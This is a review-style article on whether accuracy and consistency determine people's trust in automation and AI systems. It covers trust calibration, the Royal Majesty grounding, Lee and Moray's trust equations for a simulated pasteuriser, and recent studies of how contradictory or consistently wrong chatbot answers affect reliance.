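# User trust in predictive systems: whether accuracy and consistency determine it, and how it is measured

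## What trust in a predictive system means, and what a formula for it would claim

Trust in a predictive system is a person's attitude toward a forecast, classifier, automatic controller or chatbot when they must decide what to do with its output. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, in process plants, cockpits and cars and more recently with machine-learning models. Some have tried to write it as a function of how well the system performs. Trust matters in practice because people act on a poor system's errors when they trust it, and do work a good system could have done for them when they don't.

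*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes Linda Winthrop, a data analyst in the planning department of a large bank, who may have been a distrustful user. She fed figures from a central data bank into forecasting models, whose results guided marketing and credit decisions. The system sometimes garbled or lost her data. Even when it didn't, she doubted that it performed the right calculations, so she kept parallel records and reworked most of the arithmetic by hand. Her reports took almost twice as long as they should have.

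### The simplest formula

What would have made her trust the system? The obvious answer is that it should get things right, and do so dependably:

trust = f(accuracy, consistency)

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are right or, for numerical outputs, how close they are to the true values. Consistency is regularity of behaviour, which can mean at least three different things. The formula is crude, but it implies three claims that evidence could contradict.

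Under the formula, trust depends only on accuracy and consistency. If both stayed fixed, changing the screen, the stakes or the explanation of how the system works would not affect trust. Trust would also rise with each input, so people would trust a system more if it became more accurate without becoming less consistent. The function f would be the same for everybody, so two users with the same evidence would trust the system equally.

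The claim that trust rises with performance leaves the shape of the curve open. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much of the later research builds on, call trust a "non-linear function of automation performance". Some of the experiments they survey suggest that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, though estimates of that level range from 90% down to 60%. This is consistent with the formula, since trust would still be higher at higher levels of reliability. Another result in the review is harder to reconcile with it. People trust a system less if it starts out unreliable and then improves than if it starts out reliable and then declines. If the order of successes and failures matters, an overall accuracy figure omits something that affects trust.

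A formula for trust would also have to specify whether accuracy means the system's overall accuracy or the accuracy its user perceives. A system's performance can affect a person's attitude only through what that person sees or hears of it, and the two can differ greatly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) attribute much of the neglect of automation to false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the hazard is. If an alarm is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a hazard, and a hazard is present on one occasion in 10,000, the alarm will sound about 101 times over 10,000 occasions, and about 100 of those will be false. A user who notices the alarm only when it sounds will therefore find it wrong almost every time, even though it is 99% accurate overall.

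### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. So a loan officer who uses a credit score can trust it only if a default would hurt and the officer knows that the score might be wrong. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that experimenters do not measure trust when they ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task whose answer those people already know.

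Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See sort out the disagreement with a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system lead to an attitude towards it, the attitude contributes to an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving the task to it.

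A user's intention to use a system depends on more than trust. Workload, the effort of switching the system on, perceived risk and the user's self-confidence (their belief in their ability to do the task unaided) also help shape it. Even an operator who intends to use an automatic controller may run out of time to engage it.

Two of Zuboff's banks show why use is an unreliable measure of trust. Linda Winthrop relied on a system she did not trust because her job depended on it. At another bank, managers installed software for routine credit calculations, and six months later none of the department's twenty analysts had used it. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one asked. That complaint is about losing the interesting part of the job, and it would apply even if the software never made a mistake. A researcher relying on usage logs would conclude that Winthrop trusted her system and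 that the analysts distrusted theirs. The first conclusion would be wrong, and quite possibly the second would be too. Researchers therefore also use questionnaires, which have their own problems.

How much evidence people get about a system also depends on how much they trusted it to begin with, which makes the formula's claim about equal evidence hard to test. Someone who has switched an automatic pump controller to manual cannot see how well it would have done, so they get no evidence that could correct their distrust. Lee and See think this may explain some of the large differences between people. An operator who is slightly more trusting uses the controller, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while a slightly warier one runs the pump by hand and stays wary. People also seem to differ in how they respond to the evidence they get. In several of the studies that Lee and See review,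 some participants' trust changed a good deal as the automation's capability changed, while others' changed little.

A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually does what people trust it to do. Jacovi and colleagues insist on naming that task, which they call a contract. For example, a model can be trustworthy for predicting defaults but not for judging applicants from different groups fairly. Trust and trustworthiness don't always match, since people trust some bad systems and ignore some good ones.

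Users who trust a trustworthy system might do so only by luck. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive. The model may well be good, because a developer who could afford designers could probably afford engineers too. But if someone secretly made the model's predictions much worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's real capability would change the trust. Researchers can test this by measuring trust before and after making the model better or worse. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

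People can therefore place unwarranted trust in a good model, and they won't be let down until the model gets worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same point, that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of fitting the system, without being warranted. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, uses the idea to criticize a common practice in his field, in which researchers show people an explanation of a model, ask them to rate their trust, and count a higher rating as a success. A good explanation of a poor model should lower the rating, so researchers can't interpret a rise in trust without knowing how good the model is.

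If the simple formula were true, people who saw a fair sample of a system's work would have almost no unwarranted trust in its performance, because only real performance would affect their trust. Yet Lee and See report that cool colours and a balanced layout can induce trust in a web site, and that a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Judging a web page or an article is quite different from relying on a controller or a forecast, but these findings still count against the claim that only performance matters.

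### Three things called consistency

The word "consistency" hides a choice, and the formula says something different depending on how one makes it.

Consistency can mean that errors are always the same size. Suppose one temperature forecast is always two degrees too high, and another is either two degrees too high or two degrees too low, with equal probability. Both miss by two degrees every day, so they are equally accurate by the usual measure of average error. But anyone who knows the first forecast's pattern can subtract two degrees and be exactly right, while no fixed correction works for the second.

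Consistency can also mean giving the same answer to the same question. A chatbot that gives one date for a treaty in the morning and another in the afternoon is inconsistent, and at least one of its answers must be wrong. But a chatbot that gives the same wrong date every time is perfectly consistent and has an accuracy of zero on that question.

Consistency can also mean making errors in the same kinds of case over time. A credit model that misjudges self-employed applicants both this year and next is consistent in this sense, but would stop being so if an update shifted its mistakes to another group. Jacovi and colleagues use a roughly similar model to argue against the idea that trust in a model's correctness is trust in its overall score. Their model chooses between two answers and does no better than chance, but its errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal.

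Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half self-employed, and the model is right about 90% of the salaried and 10% of the self-employed. Overall it is right 50% of the time. A loan officer who knows this pattern can follow the model on salaried applicants, do the opposite of what it recommends on the rest, and be right 90% of the time. The model is no more accurate than before, but the officer knows its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means believing that one can tell its right cases from its wrong ones. That may be too strong as an account of what ordinary users have in mind, but the example does show that a model's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy.

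### Matching trust to capability

Whether a given amount of trust is too much or too little depends on the system. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they distinguish several ways trust can fail to match the system.

Calibration is the match between a user's trust in a system and the system's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

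Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose someone uses three systems that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and rates their trust in them at 74, 75 and 76 out of 100. Their average trust matches the systems' average accuracy, but the resolution is very poor. A thirty-point difference in accuracy corresponds to only a two-point difference in trust, so this person will rely on the worst system almost as heavily as on the best.

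Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. When functional specificity is high, people trust one mode or component and doubt another. When temporal specificity is high, their trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only its long-run record as it does when temporal specificity is low.

When people's trust in a system does not match its capabilities, they tend to misuse it, relying on it where they should not, or disuse it, rejecting it where it could have helped. For single pieces of advice, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both, and researchers score it in several ways.

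The standard example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. On June 10, 1995, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the error to the antenna cable of the satellite positioning (GPS) receiver, which had disconnected within about an hour of departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot could not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted slowly west, and the crew did not notice for more than 34 hours.

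The receiver showed that it had changed mode in very small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. Its warning sound lasted one second. The officers seem to have relied instead on an alarm that compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate. Once the receiver had lost the satellites, both figures came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but took the coordinates from the same receiver. An independent radio navigation system was on board, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed. In the last hours the lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, then blue and white water ahead, and the officer on watch acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

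The NTSB listed "overreliance on the automated features" among the probable causes, along with poor training and poor design. It also suggested that the officers had not checked a second source because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. Measured against that record, their trust was about right, and the formula would have predicted it. They lacked temporal specificity, and little in their experience had prepared them to develop it. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the owner had bought none of the manufacturer's training, and the officer on watch at the end had learned the system from manuals and by using it or watching others use it in routine conditions, so he had probably seen very few failures.

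Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. The case comes from Zuboff's 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, by Burton-Jones, collects passages from the book in which operators describe a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data" and a feeling that they could no longer see or touch their work. One operator had been able to tell how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of the book, mentions that operators at the pulp mills made do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk.

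None of these complaints is about the rate of errors. Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why someone built it). Accuracy and most of what people mean by consistency fall under performance. The mill operators could no longer see the process, so they had lost their own way of checking whether the numbers on the screen were true.

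## A simulated dairy plant: trust written as a time series

The mill operators lost several things at once when the screens arrived, so we can't tell from their accounts how much of their mistrust came from the system's actual record. To find that out, a researcher needs to control when the plant breaks down. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment that did this with a simulated pasteurisation plant, like those used in dairies but processing orange juice.

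Pasteurising juice means heating it enough to kill bacteria. The juice burns if it gets too hot and has to go round again if it stays too cool. The operator tried to produce as much as possible while avoiding both, by adjusting the heater and the rates of the juice and steam pumps. Each could be set by hand or left to an automatic controller. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial.

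A pump had a temporary fault on trial 26, and a lasting fault began on trial 40. A faulty pump's rate was off by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. The error varied randomly around that average, so the pump was both inaccurate and inconsistent. Muir and Moray's experiments with similar pumps separate inaccuracy from inconsistency.

### The equation

With 60 ratings from each person, Lee and Moray could do more than compare average trust before and after a fault. They fitted an equation that predicts trust on each trial from the events of that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, print it with its coefficients. Multiplied out, it is:

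trust(t) = 0.570 trust(t−1) − 0.740 fault(t) + 0.296 fault(t−1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.013 performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the previous one. Fault is 0 for a pump with no fault and 1 to 4 for the four sizes of error. Performance is the plant's result as a percentage of the best possible.

The first term is inertia, meaning that 57% of the last trial's trust carries over to this one. The effect of a single event therefore fades quickly but never quite reaches zero. If the carried-over share were 0.6, for example, 60% of a one-time drop in trust would remain after one trial, 36% after two, and about 8% (0.6⁵) after five.

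The fault terms describe the pump's direct effect on trust. A fault lowers trust by 0.74 points per step of the code on the trial where it occurs, and the equation adds back 0.296 points per step on the next trial. Trust also rises with performance, mostly that of the current trial. Performance is the joint result of the operator and the automation, so an operator who compensates well for a bad pump should trust the plant more than a clumsy one with the same pump. But because the fault has its own negative coefficient, even an operator who compensated perfectly and lost no juice would trust the plant less than if the pump had worked.

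The same equation distinguishes a passing fault from a lasting one. The table shows how many points of trust a fault of the largest size removes if performance stays constant.

| Trial | Passing fault | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault appears | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One trial later | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Two trials later | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Three trials later | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Long run | 0 | 4.1 |

After a passing fault, trust recovers most of the way at once and the rest gradually. Under a lasting fault, it keeps falling for several trials even though the pump is getting no worse. Lee and See report that real operators' trust declines only until they understand the fault and learn to work around it. The equation can account for this through performance, since a lasting performance gain of 20 percentage points would eventually restore about 2.3 points of trust.

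So current accuracy isn't enough to predict trust, even in a simple plant with one operator and a known fault. Two people who see the same pump perform identically on this trial will report different trust if only one of them saw it fail on the last trial. Lee and Moray also tried adding faults and performance from two and three trials back, but Moray told Raeth and Reising that this did not improve the fit. The previous trial's trust already reflects those earlier trials, with older ones counting less, so the result doesn't mean operators had forgotten them.

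With no faults and performance held at 100%, the equation predicts that trust will settle at 11.4 on a scale with a maximum of 10. It describes the conditions the participants experienced, and there is no reason to expect its coefficients to hold elsewhere.

Each step in the original data lasted six minutes, so half of a shock to trust would take about seven minutes to fade by inertia alone. Raeth and Reising applied the same coefficients to twelve-second steps to predict how fighter pilots would trust a cockpit aid. They also replaced the values from the previous step with a weighted average over several past steps. In their simulation of a mission with two faults, trust returned to 90% of its maximum about 15 to 21 minutes after the second fault cleared. They point out the mismatch in time steps, and they had no trust ratings from pilots to check the result against. Recovery can begin much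 sooner. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment on automated driving with 20 people in each group, trust fell after the first failure and had risen significantly ten seconds after the second ended. How long trust takes to recover seems to depend a good deal on the task, and perhaps on how often the experimenter asks for ratings.

### Trust minus self-confidence

A rating of trust doesn't settle whether an operator will switch the controller on. Someone may think poorly of it and still prefer it to their own efforts. Lee and Moray took this up in a second study, published in 1994, which asked operators to rate their self-confidence in manual control as well as their trust. The model that came out of it predicts how much of a trial the operator leaves to the automatic controller:

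automatic(t) = φ automatic(t−1) + A₁ [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ bias + noise(t)

The difference in the square brackets matters most for the theory. An operator who trusts the controller at 6 and their own hands at 4 should lean towards automatic control. One who trusts the controller at 8 but themselves at 9 should lean towards manual control, even though they trust the controller more than the first operator does. The remaining terms are habit (φ is the weight on the previous trial's use), a fixed personal bias for or against automation, and chance.

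Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, on which this work is based, reports that the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. In a further experiment, the model also described operators' behaviour under different faults, and its fitted biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

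These figures are high for a model of human behaviour, but trust doesn't account for all of the fit. People who used the controller on one trial mostly used it on the next, and a model that includes the previous trial's use will predict that well whatever the reason for it. The personal biases also improve the fit, and they suggest that no single function describes everyone, because two operators with the same trust, self-confidence and habits could still make different choices.

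Other experiments support the role of self-confidence more directly. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers, in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The errors were no worse in the familiar city, but drivers there were more confident that they could manage without help. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that based its performance on their own behaviour and did exactly as well, a preference that is hard to explain by accuracy.

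Low self-confidence can also make people rely on a system they have good reason to doubt. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real-world automation system, notes that participants in the pasteurisation experiments used automatic control when they could not manage the plant by hand, including during faults. A researcher who looked only at when they used automatic control might call this over-reliance, but it may have been the sensible choice, because the unreliable automation was still useful to them.

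Even when trust follows performance, people's reliance on a system also depends on other things, including whether they think they are working with a machine or a person. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in *The dynamics of trust* (2000), let participants in a simulated process plant hand a pump over either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust and delegation rose and fell together in both, but the link was weaker when participants thought their partner was human. They then also considered how trustworthy they would seem to the partner, and were more likely to hand over the pump if they thought they would not seem very trustworthy.

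### A controller that nobody is using

Inertia alone is too weak to explain why a bad start does lasting damage to trust, or why trust in the 1992 experiment did not fully recover when the pump became reliable again. In the first equation, only about 6% of a shock remains after five trials, so the effect of a bad start should soon fade.

The time-series model leaves out the feedback loop between trust and evidence. An operator who has switched a controller off can't see that it has been repaired, so the distrust persists. Lee found that operators monitored untrusted automation more often, so while the controller is still running, doubt at first gives them more evidence. Doubt cuts the evidence off only when it becomes strong enough to make them take over.

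Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built this loop into a model. Decision field theory is a mathematical account of deliberation in which a person's attention moves between possible outcomes, a preference builds up step by step, and a choice follows once the preference crosses a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision. Gao and Lee needed a chain of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator learns before the next, so they added beliefs about how capable the automation is:

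- If the operator can see the automation at work: belief(n) = belief(n−1) + [capability(n−1) − belief(n−1)] / b₁
- If not: belief(n) = belief(n−1) + [initial belief − belief(n−1)] / b₀
- trust(n) = (1 − s) trust(n−1) + s belief(n) + noise

The operator's belief about the automation's capability moves towards the true value when they can observe that capability, and drifts back towards their first impression when they can't. A clear display means a small b₁, so belief updates quickly. Trust then follows belief at a speed set by s. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill by the same rules. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic control when preference rises above a threshold θ and to manual when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, they stay in their current mode.

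An invented example shows how this can trap an operator. Suppose the automation's capability is 0.9 and the operator's is 0.6, the display is perfectly clear, there is no noise, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.27. Preference starts at 0.3, so the controller is on. A fault cuts the controller's capability to 0.2, trust falls in steps to 0.55, 0.375 and 0.29, and at the third step the operator switches to manual control. A technician then repairs the fault. If the operator can watch the controller's output while it is off, trust recovers and the controller is on again five steps later. If they can see the output only while using the controller, their belief about its capability stays near 0.2, apart from a slow drift towards their first impression. With b₀ at 50, the value Gao and Lee mention as fitting slightly better than the extremes, they take more than 150 steps to switch it back on. With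 a slower drift, they might never do so before the plant closes.

Gao and Lee checked the model against an experiment in which 24 people ran a later version of the juice plant, with faults that grew over ten trials in either the automatic or the manual controls. Some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. The model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in the pattern of reliance in the four conditions. It also reproduced people's tendency to spend mostly either a whole trial in automatic control or none of it. In the simulation, the chance of using automatic control rises from about 11% when trust is half a point below self-confidence to about 95% when it is half a point above, so small changes can switch people from one mode to the other when trust and self-confidence are nearly equal.

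The inertia of trust appears to account for little of this success, judging by the tests that Gao and Lee ran on the condition with the 79% fit. When they removed the inertia by setting s to 1, the fit fell only to 77%, but when they removed the threshold, it fell to 6%. People were slow to change modes mainly because they switched only when trust and self-confidence differed by a sizeable amount. Records of reliance alone could hardly have revealed that trust has inertia, so the case for it rests on the ratings. The model follows the ratings fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90 for trust and between 0.47 and 0.86 for self-confidence. The 0.47 is largely due to one participant, whose confidence plunged when a fault began while the others' did not.

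The experiment also could not test the trap, because every trial began in automatic control and participants always saw the automation whether they trusted it or not. Gao and Lee therefore treated it as always visible, and their comparison of visible and hidden automation is a simulation. The simulation offers a good explanation of why some earlier experiments found that people returned promptly to a repaired system and others found that they did not. But those experiments differed in more than what the operator could see, and the model reduces everything the automation can do to a single number based on the occurrence of faults.

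Operators can also escape the trap by experimenting. Lee and See note that people sometimes deliberately sacrifice performance to learn how a system behaves, for instance by handing it control just to see what it does. An operator who does this occasionally will find out about the repair. In the model, trust can recover only by slowly returning to the operator's first impression, which doesn't help if that impression was bad.

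## Steady errors, erratic errors and contradictory answers: whether consistency counts apart from accuracy

The faulty pump in Lee and Moray's juice plant missed its target by a different amount each time. Its operators may have lost trust because it was wrong, or because they never knew how wrong it would be. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter needs to compare a pump that always errs by the same amount with one whose error varies. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used both kinds in a similar simulated plant.

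According to Lee and See's summary of this result and that of a later study by Moray and two colleagues, a small fault whose effects operators could not predict reduced their trust more than a large, constant fault did. If only the size of errors mattered, the large fault should have reduced trust more, so their summary implies that consistency (errors of constant size) matters apart from accuracy.

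Muir and Moray conclude that operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Their abstract does not mention the contrast between constant and variable errors.

Both accounts could be true, since a pump whose error varies may look less competent than one whose error is fixed. But in that case people judge competence partly by consistency, and the formula shouldn't list consistency as a second input. The formula also has trouble with the harmless faults, which lowered trust without changing how close the plant's output came to its target. It fits them only if accuracy means the accuracy of the faulty part, not of the plant's output. Even that may be too narrow, because operators who distrusted one function of a component also came to distrust another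 function of it, though their distrust did not spread to independent components.

Jieun Lee (2020), who is not the John Lee of the 1992 experiment, later tried to repeat the work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Lee rebuilt the plant and ran the tasks again, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. The dissertation concludes that the type of failure can have a relatively small effect on trust in such tasks, and that users probably care more about whether a failure poses a critical risk. An experiment with 12 people could easily miss a moderate effect, so this doesn't refute the older finding, but it is a reason not to treat that finding as settled.

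### What a steady error is worth

Operators would have good reason to prefer a steady error, whether or not they do. Suppose one temperature forecast is always 5 degrees too high. Another is right on average, but its errors vary at random with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which for an error with a fixed part b and a random part of standard deviation σ is

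mean squared error = b² + σ²

The steady forecast scores 5² + 0 = 25 and the erratic one 0 + 3² = 9, so the erratic forecast is more accurate. But a user who knows about the fixed error can subtract 5 degrees every day. The steady forecast's score then falls to 0, while the other's stays at 9.

Most real forecasts have both kinds of error. With a fixed error of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the score is 34. If the user estimates the fixed part by averaging the last n errors, and the errors are independent, the corrected score is 9(1 + 1/n), which is 18 after one day and 9.9 after ten. A user can fully correct a purely steady forecast after one day. Both corrections require knowing the actual temperature, and a user who never learns it should prefer the erratic forecast.

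A pump operator usually discovers a steady error. If the pump delivers ten units less than the setting, the operator can set it ten units higher. Operators adapt to a lasting fault in this way, and Lee and See add that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This makes sense if people trust a machine according to how well they can perform with it. An operator can perform well with a pump that is badly but predictably wrong, although correcting for the error takes some attention.

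Another possible explanation for the damage done by small erratic faults is that trust tends to depend on a system's worst behaviour, as Lee and See also note. If the erratic forecast's errors follow a bell curve, it will miss by more than 5 degrees about one day in ten, while the steady forecast never misses by that much. A user who remembers those days may trust the erratic forecast less, even if they never thought of correcting the steady one. On this explanation, people dislike inconsistency only because it produces some large errors.

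### Predictability, dependability and faith

Muir based a theory of when regular behaviour should matter most on work by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close relationships. In their account, trust rests first on predictability (how well one can anticipate what a partner will do), then on dependability (how consistently the partner behaves), and finally on faith, a general judgement that one can rely on the partner. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order.

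The 1996 experiments found the opposite. Faith mattered most early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that a written description had told operators what the automation was for, which gave them some grounds for faith before they saw it operate, but they could judge its predictability only after watching it for a while. Lee and See therefore treat the three as kinds of evidence that people use as they become available, rather than as stages.

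The order may not need an explanation, because a later study did not find it. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the original procedure with undergraduates, who went through a training programme and then ran the plant with various errors. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Unlike the original operators, the participants used automatic control more than manual control, and they did well with it.

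The follow-up *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* reports two more experiments by the same group, one of them with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability again predicted trust best at the start, and predictability and faith became important later. This fits neither the order Muir expected nor the reverse. Jieun Lee's dissertation also found dependability to be the best predictor in an experiment on partly automated driving, so the result isn't limited to pasteurisers.

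These analyses relate one rating to another, so they do not establish that consistency affects trust, even though dependability is more or less consistency as users perceive it. In ordinary speech, calling a machine dependable is close to saying that one trusts it, and people who give similar answers to similar questions will produce a strong correlation whatever the machine does. Only experiments that change how regularly a system actually behaves can show whether regularity matters. For control systems, the most direct of these are still the ones that compare constant and variable errors.

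### Answers that contradict each other

With a chatbot, consistency usually means giving the same answer to the same question. Users can't correct a wrong answer about history by subtracting a fixed amount, as they can with a steady numerical error. But unlike with an erratic pump, they can tell from a chatbot's contradictions that something is wrong even when they don't know the truth.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested how people respond to contradictory answers. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, a question that only about 20% of people in a pilot answered correctly. Participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, each arguing for either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. The passages came from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

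After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, participants who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity about 0.16 standard deviations lower, a small effect, and scored slightly better on questions about what they had read. Several said the conflict had made them stop and think.

The researchers also counted how many people switched from their own answer to the AI's. The table regroups their counts and covers only people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Where three passages contained conflicting answers, the majority answer counts as the AI's.

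| Passages read | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three, all agreeing | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three, with one disagreeing | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When one passage disagreed, the share of people who switched fell from about 95% to about 70%. It fell by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The contradiction made people warier, but it doesn't seem to have helped them tell good advice from bad. The numbers are small and come from a single question, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

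A single answer can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, each with a response from a made-up model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants received no feedback. Some responses included an explanation, and three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to be inconsistent. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

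Participants agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when there was no explanation, 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was inconsistent. Inconsistency therefore roughly cancelled the extra persuasion from an explanation, but participants still usually accepted an answer that its own figures refuted.

Kim and colleagues didn't choose which explanations would be inconsistent, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also make people less willing to accept right answers. The Nobel experiment suggests they would.

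Contradictory answers can at least prompt people to check. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One asked whether Tesla had launched its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first said the launch was in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed, asked three more rounds of questions and got the right answer.

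How much inconsistency matters also depends on what people think they are using. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied on a model's inconsistent responses 62% of the time, less often than on its consistent ones. Videos about language models had little effect on reliance overall, but participants who had first watched one presenting the models as machines relied on inconsistent responses 57% of the time, a difference that accuracy and consistency alone cannot explain.

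People can even take inconsistency as a good sign. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and, at other points in the session, sets of ten answers to the same question. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between one answer and ten, but a study this small could easily miss a difference. In interviews, one participant said that the similarity of the ten answers made the model seem "pretty reliable". Another thought that varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how much the model knew, whether or not all of it was true, but said that disagreement on a more obscure question would reduce their trust.

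### The same wrong answer every time

If contradictions make people doubt a system, people may also trust a system too much because it never contradicts itself. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent each time someone asks. A user who asks the same question three times and gets the same answer each time can be about 98% sure of it, because three right answers (0.8³ = 0.512) are 64 times as likely as three wrong ones (0.2³ = 0.008). If the chatbot is instead right on 80% of questions but always repeats its first answer, asking again adds no information, and the user should still be only 80% sure.

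Users of the temperature forecasts could measure a steady error and subtract it, so it was better than an erratic one. But a steady error is worse for someone who asks a chatbot a question and never learns the truth, because asking again won't expose it.

Users will rarely see current models reverse an answer outright. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), most small models gave consistent answers to repeated multiple-choice questions 50% to 80% of the time, but medium-sized ones did so more than 95% of the time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots judged the same presidential actions twice in a day. Claude models switched between approval and disapproval in less than 1% of cases, and Gemini in almost 4%.

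Consistent answers are still more likely to be correct on average. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) covers 23,170 observations in which models answered the same question in several altered forms. The odds of error were about eight times as high when the answers varied as when they were consistent. But 5.24% of all observations were consistent and wrong, and in 77.7% of those the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every version.

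Consistent errors are concentrated on hard tasks, where users most need a warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that three of four models were right less often on hard tasks when they behaved consistently. Automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent results on these tasks as wrong, but around 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different wording. That leaves about 36 real errors, still more than half of the 61.

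A less accurate model can be more consistent than a more accurate one. Among the small models in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate. On 77 of 200 medical questions, it chose the same wrong option for all five phrasings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation between accuracy and consistency of −0.51 among smaller models and +0.79 among larger ones. Users could therefore treat consistency as a rough guide to accuracy when comparing two large models, but it would mislead them when comparing small ones.

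When models are similarly accurate, the more consistent one isn't necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on serious clinical mistakes that doctors had identified, presenting each situation in several superficially different forms. Among models with equal benchmark performance, the more self-consistent ones made the same mistake more often. A test on legal documents described in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) also found persistent errors. A model called Astra gave the same label every time on 28 of 30 items, and on six of those the label was wrong.

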